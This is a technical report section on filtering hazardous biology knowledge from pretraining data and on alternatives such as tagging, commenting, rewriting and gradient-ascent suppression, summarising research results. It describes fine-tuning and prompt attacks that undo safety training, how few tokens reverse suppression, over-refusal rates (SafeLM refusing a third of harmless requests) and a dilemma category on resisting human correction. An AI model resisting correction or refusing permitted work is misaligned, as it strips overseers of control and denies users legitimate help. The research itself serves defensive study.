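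There is also evidence that models can learn almost nothing from the text a filter misses until its share of the training data passes a threshold, and then learn much of it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 30% of the training data or less, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts in them. At 40%, it learned about 80%. Longer training did not help much. At a 20% share, the model still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 200 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which goes to whatever improves its predictions most.

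The exact percentages depend on how many facts there are and how often each one appears, so they do not carry over to hazards. But the pattern supports both sides of the dispute. A small model may learn nothing from the text a filter misses, but a larger model trained on the same mixture could learn most of it, because larger models can learn from text that makes up a smaller share of the mixture.

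Removing some biographies at random, while keeping biographies' share of the training data fixed, led the model to learn more facts because each remaining biography appeared more often. A filter that misses many copies of one protocol may therefore do more harm than one that misses the same amount of varied text.

A capable model might also use text that is harmless on its own to work out what a filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. But it already knew about Paris and only had to identify it. Inventing a missing laboratory step from scattered papers could be much harder.

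In the protein study, models did not readily make up for a missing virus family by learning from other families. But harmless data did restore part of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved, so a gap remained between the two.

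Filtering out a whole field leaves fewer clues to the removed material than filtering out only a narrow topic. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering entire scientific or engineering fields can protect more durably than filtering niche topics. Broader filtering also removes more science from the training data.

Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. Very capable models might learn from the few samples that the filter misses, or from examples they find with a search tool. The researchers still expect filtering to help in that case, because a model that doesn't know a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give safety classifiers more to detect. That benefit depends on monitoring, so it offers little protection once a model's weights are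 public.

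## What to do with flagged documents

Most of the hazard filters described so far delete the documents they flag, but developers can also replace a flagged document, show it to the model less often, rewrite it, tag it, add a comment to it, or train the model to predict it badly. These actions leave the model with very different knowledge, and a wrong flag does more harm under some than under others.

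| Action | What the model learns from a dangerous document | What a wrong flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nothing | The harmless document |
| Replace | Nothing, but it learns something harmless instead | The difference in value between the two documents |
| Downweight | Less, but possibly enough | Part of the document's value |
| Rewrite | Whatever the rewriting keeps | Computation, and any errors the rewriting adds |
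| Tag or comment | The whole content, linked to a warning or a judgement | A misplaced warning or comment |
| Train against | To predict such text badly | Damage to a harmless subject |

### Dropping and replacing

Dropping documents leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues wanted all their models to train on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones made slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. In effect, they replaced the dropped documents with repeats of ordinary ones.

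Replacing dropped documents with random ones restores little of the subject that lost the most. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 10,000 on virology, and a filter drops 5,000 of these along with 45,000 others. If the developer replaces them with 50,000 random documents from the remaining corpus, only about 260 will be on virology. This is why O'Brien and colleagues chose the replacements for their weak filter from documents that the classifier had cleared.

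Such replacements are also more likely to be hazardous documents that the filter missed. In the earlier example of a two-stage filter on a billion documents, the classifier cleared about 80 million of the documents the list had caught, including 4,900 hazardous ones. That is about one in 16,000, roughly nine times the rate of one in 144,000 among all the documents the filter kept. A developer should therefore check replacements from this pool with a different classifier before repeating them.

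### Showing some documents less often

Quality filters increasingly determine how often a document appears in the training data instead of whether it appears at all. Su and colleagues sorted Nemotron-CC into five quality levels and used a weighted version of the corpus for their 15-trillion-token run. In one of their smaller experiments, the training mix contained eight copies of the high-quality documents and less of the medium- and low-quality text.

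Suppose a developer weights Nemotron-CC's quality levels by using the high level four times, the medium-high level twice and the medium level once, and by sampling half of the medium-low level and a quarter of the low level. The high level's share of the real text rises from 12.6% to 38%, and the low level's falls from 9.2% to under 2%. A good page that the classifiers wrongly put in the low level still has a one-in-four chance of reaching the model.

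Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, also gives more weight to better documents by repeating them, 2 to 7 times according to Minder and colleagues, who trained on a sample of it. Repetition makes a hazard filter's misses worse, because the model may train seven times on a well-written virology protocol that gets past the filter and scores highly for quality.

Downweighting is a weak defence against dangerous knowledge, because a model may learn a fact long before it has seen every copy. As a simple illustration, suppose that each exposure to a fact gives the model an independent 5% chance of learning it permanently. After n exposures, the chance that it has learned the fact is

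1 − 0.95ⁿ

If the corpus contains 100 copies, the weights work out as follows:

| Weight | Exposures | Chance of learning the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 1/2 | 50 | 92% |
| 1/4 | 25 | 72% |
| 1/10 | 10 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Halving the weight of flagged documents halves the exposures but barely changes the result. A longer run can also cancel the reduction. A weight of one-tenth cuts 100 exposures to 10, but drawing ten times as many tokens from the same weighted corpus brings the number back to 100.

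Downweighting could sometimes work better than the table's simple formula suggests, because Gu and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from invented biographies until these made up a large enough share of the training data. But that threshold depended on the size of the model, and a developer can't count on staying below it.

### Rewriting for quality

Su and colleagues rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. They also made new versions of high-quality pages, because such pages are scarce and lose value with repetition. These versions were a Wikipedia-style passage, questions and answers, a condensed passage, an extract of the knowledge in the page and a list of its key facts. The researchers used Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters. It tended to oversimplify long texts, so they split each document into short segments.

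They measured the effect by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each.

| Training mix | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| With original low-quality pages | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| With those pages rewritten | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| With eight copies of high-quality pages | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| With four of the eight copies replaced by rewrites | 53.6% | 56.7% |

Rewriting raised the average score by 1.5 points for low-quality pages and 0.9 for high-quality ones. It slightly lowered some scores, including MMLU for the low-quality pages. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model may have introduced false information, but they did not check the rewrites for accuracy.

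This kind of rewriting would make a hazard worse. Su and colleagues told the model to keep facts and concrete details such as numbers, which are what make a laboratory protocol dangerous. They rewrote 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages into about 1.5 trillion tokens of new versions. A dangerous page that reached the top level could be rewritten into five more versions, some clearer than the original. Developers who rewrite text should run the hazard filter before this step, and probably again on the output.

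O'Brien and colleagues tried rewriting dangerous text so that it was false. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two altered versions of the WMDP papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one changed radically, with constant references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these into the final stage of training, hoping that dangerous knowledge would be harder to teach to a model trained on false information than to one that lacked the knowledge.

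The false text made the models slightly slower to learn from the real papers, at least on multiple-choice questions. But on other tests it often raised scores on biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues suggest any text about biology, even false text, helped the models use cues in the questions. They also think altering each paper separately failed to give the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

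### Putting harmful pages in a safer context

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages for a different purpose. Their project, Safety Pretraining, tries to teach a model how to respond to harmful material, and the result was SafeLM. The project began with a classifier trained, according to the paper's abstract, on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled. The developers used it to sort 600 billion tokens of text and then treated pages differently according to their scores:

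- They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages rated 1 to 3 with more context. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- They turned pages rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why.
- They turned these refusals into articles about the ethics of the request, which they call moral education.
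- They inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text.

The tag can also steer the finished model. While the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. All the models had ordinary safety training after pretraining, and at that point almost none of them complied. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which undid much of the standard model's safety training. Attack success was then 38.8% for the standard model and 8.4% for the model trained with the full recipe.

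| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With tags added | About 8% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Each later addition reduced attack success, by about 10 points for rewriting, 8.5 for refusals, 5 for moral education and 12 for tags. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but it brought the smallest in their own figures. They added the parts in one fixed order, so we can't tell from these results how well each would work alone. Moral education may have helped less because the model had already learned from the refusals on which those articles were based.

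The tags had a large effect only when the model saw them during pretraining. When the developers introduced them during fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time. Tagging requires unsafe text, so adding the tags presumably also brought some of that text back into the training data. If so, the most successful version of the recipe did not rely on keeping the model ignorant of unsafe text.

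The "safest pages" result came from dropping every page rated 1 or more, including pages with minimal or mild problems. In the sample of Olmo 3's data that Minder and colleagues scored with the SafeLM classifier, these made up nearly a quarter of all documents. A filter that drops only pages rated 4 or 5 might not have the same effect.

### How well SafeLM held up in other tests

Outside tests of SafeLM were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a standard model from the project and one they describe only as "filtered", so it is unclear how many parts of the recipe it included. They fine-tuned each on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers for up to 1,218 steps. They also tried several attacks on the prompt and on the models' internal activity. GPT-4o then graded the answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

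The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. This is consistent with Maini and colleagues' main result, because that came from fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful answers. Pretraining on safer text may stop a model from losing its safe behaviour by accident without stopping anyone from removing it deliberately. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues had also tried on biology, worked against these attacks, but training the models to comply incompetently did not.

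Attacks on SafeLM may also fail partly because the model refuses more requests in general. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals. But on two similar tests, Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own examples instead, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Part of SafeLM's resistance therefore came from its fine-tuning data, not from pretraining.

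### Adding comments instead of deleting

Minder and colleagues compared filtering with their own method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, which keeps documents flagged as harmful in the corpus and adds a short comment to each, written in the first person by a model with good values. They hope that a model trained on many such comments will later adopt the same character as an assistant.

The comments work as follows:

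1. The SafeLM classifier flags every document it scores 3 or more. These hold 5.5% of the training tokens.
2. The researchers add a random sample of harmless documents with the same number of tokens, so that the commenting character does not appear only beside harmful text.
3. A language model reads each document up to a random point and writes a comment of about 53 tokens, guided by a list of values with 35 articles.
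4. The comment goes in at that point, after a marker that shows a change of speaker. The rest of the document can't draw on the comment, so the model learns the document as if nothing had been inserted.

The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. An unfiltered model trained on the documents without comments. A filtered model processed the same batches but learned nothing from the flagged documents. The other models trained on comments from the start, in a final stage, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models in the same way.

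Every model that had trained on comments resisted attacks better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model. Comments from the start also changed models' choices in moral dilemmas. The model that saw them only during ordinary pretraining chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. Comments only in the final stage brought no such improvement. The researchers also used their list to rank various values by priority. The priorities of models with comments from the start matched 65% to 75% of this ranking, compared with 28% to 32% for all the others, including the filtered model. This comparison covers only 16 values, so it is weak evidence by itself.

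The result favours comments over filtering as a way of teaching values, but it does not show that the harmful text was useful. The models with comments also received 2.7 billion tokens of carefully written moral reasoning, and the filtered model received none. In an ablation, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from the comments but not from the harmful documents around them followed the list of values hardly better than an unfiltered model. This suggests that learning from the comments and documents together matters, although the evidence is a single run at small scale.

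Some of the effects were also fragile. After further training on chemistry teaching material, the success rate of direct attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not the pretraining data included comments. Mixing in 5% safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The unfiltered model also did best in one category of dilemmas, which concerned resisting human correction.

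A wrong flag does little harm if developers add comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them. At the precision that the SafeLM audit found for documents rated severe, deleting them all would lose 36 other documents for each truly severe one. Commenting on those 36 would add only about 1,900 tokens. However, producing the comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to train the 3-billion-parameter model. This would matter less for a larger model, and developers could reuse the comments.

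The method is limited for dangerous knowledge because the model still trains on the full flagged document. If the document explains how to grow a pathogen, the model can learn the instructions along with an objection to them. Removing the objection would leave the instructions in the model, and the researchers could remove much of their models' tendency to refuse with a small change to the weights.

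### Marking dangerous sentences with a token

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tag technical knowledge. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it must withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, links these answers to a special token that the developer never gives to ordinary users.

They started with finished models and trained them further in two stages. The first stage used 5,000 of the WMDP biology papers and 10,000 general documents, with the token inserted before each dangerous sentence. They counted a sentence as dangerous if its embedding was closer to those of sentences about manipulating organisms than to those of sentences about treating patients. This marked 40.5% of the sentences in the papers.

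In the second stage, the models learned to answer 2,000 dangerous questions when the token came just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the token was absent. They also trained on ordinary conversations and science questions. The token is absent in normal use, so the models should refuse dangerous questions.

The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5 14B. The general score combines MMLU's questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science.

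| Method | WMDP-Bio | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the marked answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text | 22.9% | 72.7% |

A score of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The score measures what the model will say in normal use, not what it knows. Without the answer options, the model refused 87.9% of the dangerous questions and 30.1% of the virology questions in MMLU. A model given ordinary refusal training refused 48.2% of those virology questions. Token Inoculation is more selective, but refusing nearly a third of ordinary virology questions would still frustrate a student.

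Marking harmless science by mistake links it to the token, so the model refuses more harmless questions. When the researchers marked 86% of the sentences instead of 40.5%, the model did worse on virology, and when they marked too few, it answered more of the dangerous questions. However, much of the benefit came from fine-tuning. On a combined measure of safety and virology knowledge from 0 to 1, the full method scored 0.83, and a version with no marks in the first stage still scored 0.70.

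The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and the training reinforces it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when a company keeps the weights private and controls where the token can appear. A user gains nothing by typing the token into a question, because the model learned to respond to it only at the start of an answer, but someone with the weights could insert it there.

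### Training against flagged text

Gradient ascent goes further than dropping a document, because it uses the document to make the model worse at predicting similar text. *DETER* combines this with filtering. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss L on text the filter kept:

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of L on kept text)

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η is again the learning rate. A suppression step moves the other way on flagged text:

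θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of L on flagged text)

The constant c sets the suppression strength. The researchers took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps, usually with c = 5. They also tried six gentler objectives, such as training the model to copy a weaker one on medical text, but simple ascent gave the best balance.

Suppression used only 5% of the training tokens, the most medical quarter of the text that the document filter had removed. The table shows the amount of medical text that models with about a billion parameters needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much higher their loss on biology questions was than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning.

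| Method | Text needed to undo it (million tokens) | Compared with filtering | Loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 | +0.44 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 | +1.01 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 | 20.4 | +0.59 |

At about a billion parameters, suppression multiplied the text needed by 20 and damaged biology only a little more than filtering alone did. The multiplier grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 14 at 521 million.

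But 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred research papers, so a determined attacker could still undo the suppression. The advantage was also smaller on medical questions, where the suppressed model did about as well as the one trained with token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

Wrongly flagging a document does more harm with suppression than with any other action. If a harmless vaccine paper is dropped, the model can still learn the subject from other papers, but if the paper is used for suppression, training pushes the model away from predicting such text. *DETER* did not vary the quality of its classifier, so we don't know how large this harm is.

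For suppression, a developer doesn't need to find every dangerous document, only enough clear examples to cover the subject, because the effects spread beyond the documents used. The models became worse at medical text and questions from other sources. The filter still needs high recall, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

### Whether a model needs to see bad text

Several of these projects start from the idea that a model must be exposed to bad text to handle it well. Lee and colleagues cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* and Maini and colleagues as evidence that removing harmful data can make a model harder to align. They also cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which argues that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other things, so developers can suppress it more cleanly afterwards. A model that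 has seen no examples of toxic text may also fail to recognise it.

O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to what they call propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request, but not to detailed technical knowledge. They use this distinction to explain why filtering worked better for biology than for the SafeLM model. A model can learn rudeness or compliance from ordinary text, so removing the worst examples leaves it able to behave that way but takes away material it could use to learn to recognise the behaviour.

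This account is a hypothesis based on a few studies that also differ in model size, filter and type of attack. Lee and colleagues' results seem to count against it because they concern technical knowledge. In one experiment, the team varied the share of correct answers among the marked examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more dangerous knowledge tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions while answering harmless ones (rank correlation 0.54).

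But the models with less knowledge in this experiment had been trained on wrong answers, which may have confused them in a way that filtering would not. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions selectively even though they knew little medicine, but the document-filtered models did not. A model needs some biology to recognise that a question is about making a virus more infectious, but it does not need to know how to do it.

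Selective refusal matters when the model knows something dangerous. If it doesn't know the answer, a failure to refuse does much less harm, though a confident wrong answer could still mislead an ordinary user. Refusal also offers little protection once the weights are public. The case for keeping dangerous technical text is therefore stronger for a company that controls access to its model than for one that releases the weights.

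### Choosing an action

For toxicity, hatred and willingness to help with harmful requests, the evidence favours keeping much of the flagged text and adding context, comments or refusals to it. This works even with an imprecise classifier, since a wrong flag mostly adds unnecessary text. Deleting only the worst pages may still make sense, but deleting everything mildly unpleasant could make a model less safe, as it apparently did in Maini and colleagues' experiment.

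Developers should drop documents that contain dangerous technical knowledge, especially if they plan to release the model's weights, because the model can still learn the facts from documents that are tagged, commented on or given less weight in training. The classifier can have fairly low precision as long as its false positives aren't concentrated too heavily in one science, and replacing the dropped documents with harmless ones on the same subject reduces the damage. A company that keeps its weights private and wants the model to retain dual-use knowledge could instead mark the dangerous sentences with a special token. It would then need a classifier with few false positives and few false negatives, and reliable control over the token.

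Downweighting suits text whose value or harm is a matter of degree, such as spam and badly written pages, but it makes little sense for a protocol the model should never learn.

A developer can use different thresholds for dropping documents and for training against them. *DETER* dropped the top 20% of its corpus but trained against only the top 5%. This works for medicine because medical text is common. If a hazard appears in only one document in 10,000, nearly all of the top 5% would be harmless, and training against it would mostly suppress ordinary science. For a hazard this rare, a developer could drop documents at a low threshold and train against only the few thousand that experts had confirmed as dangerous.
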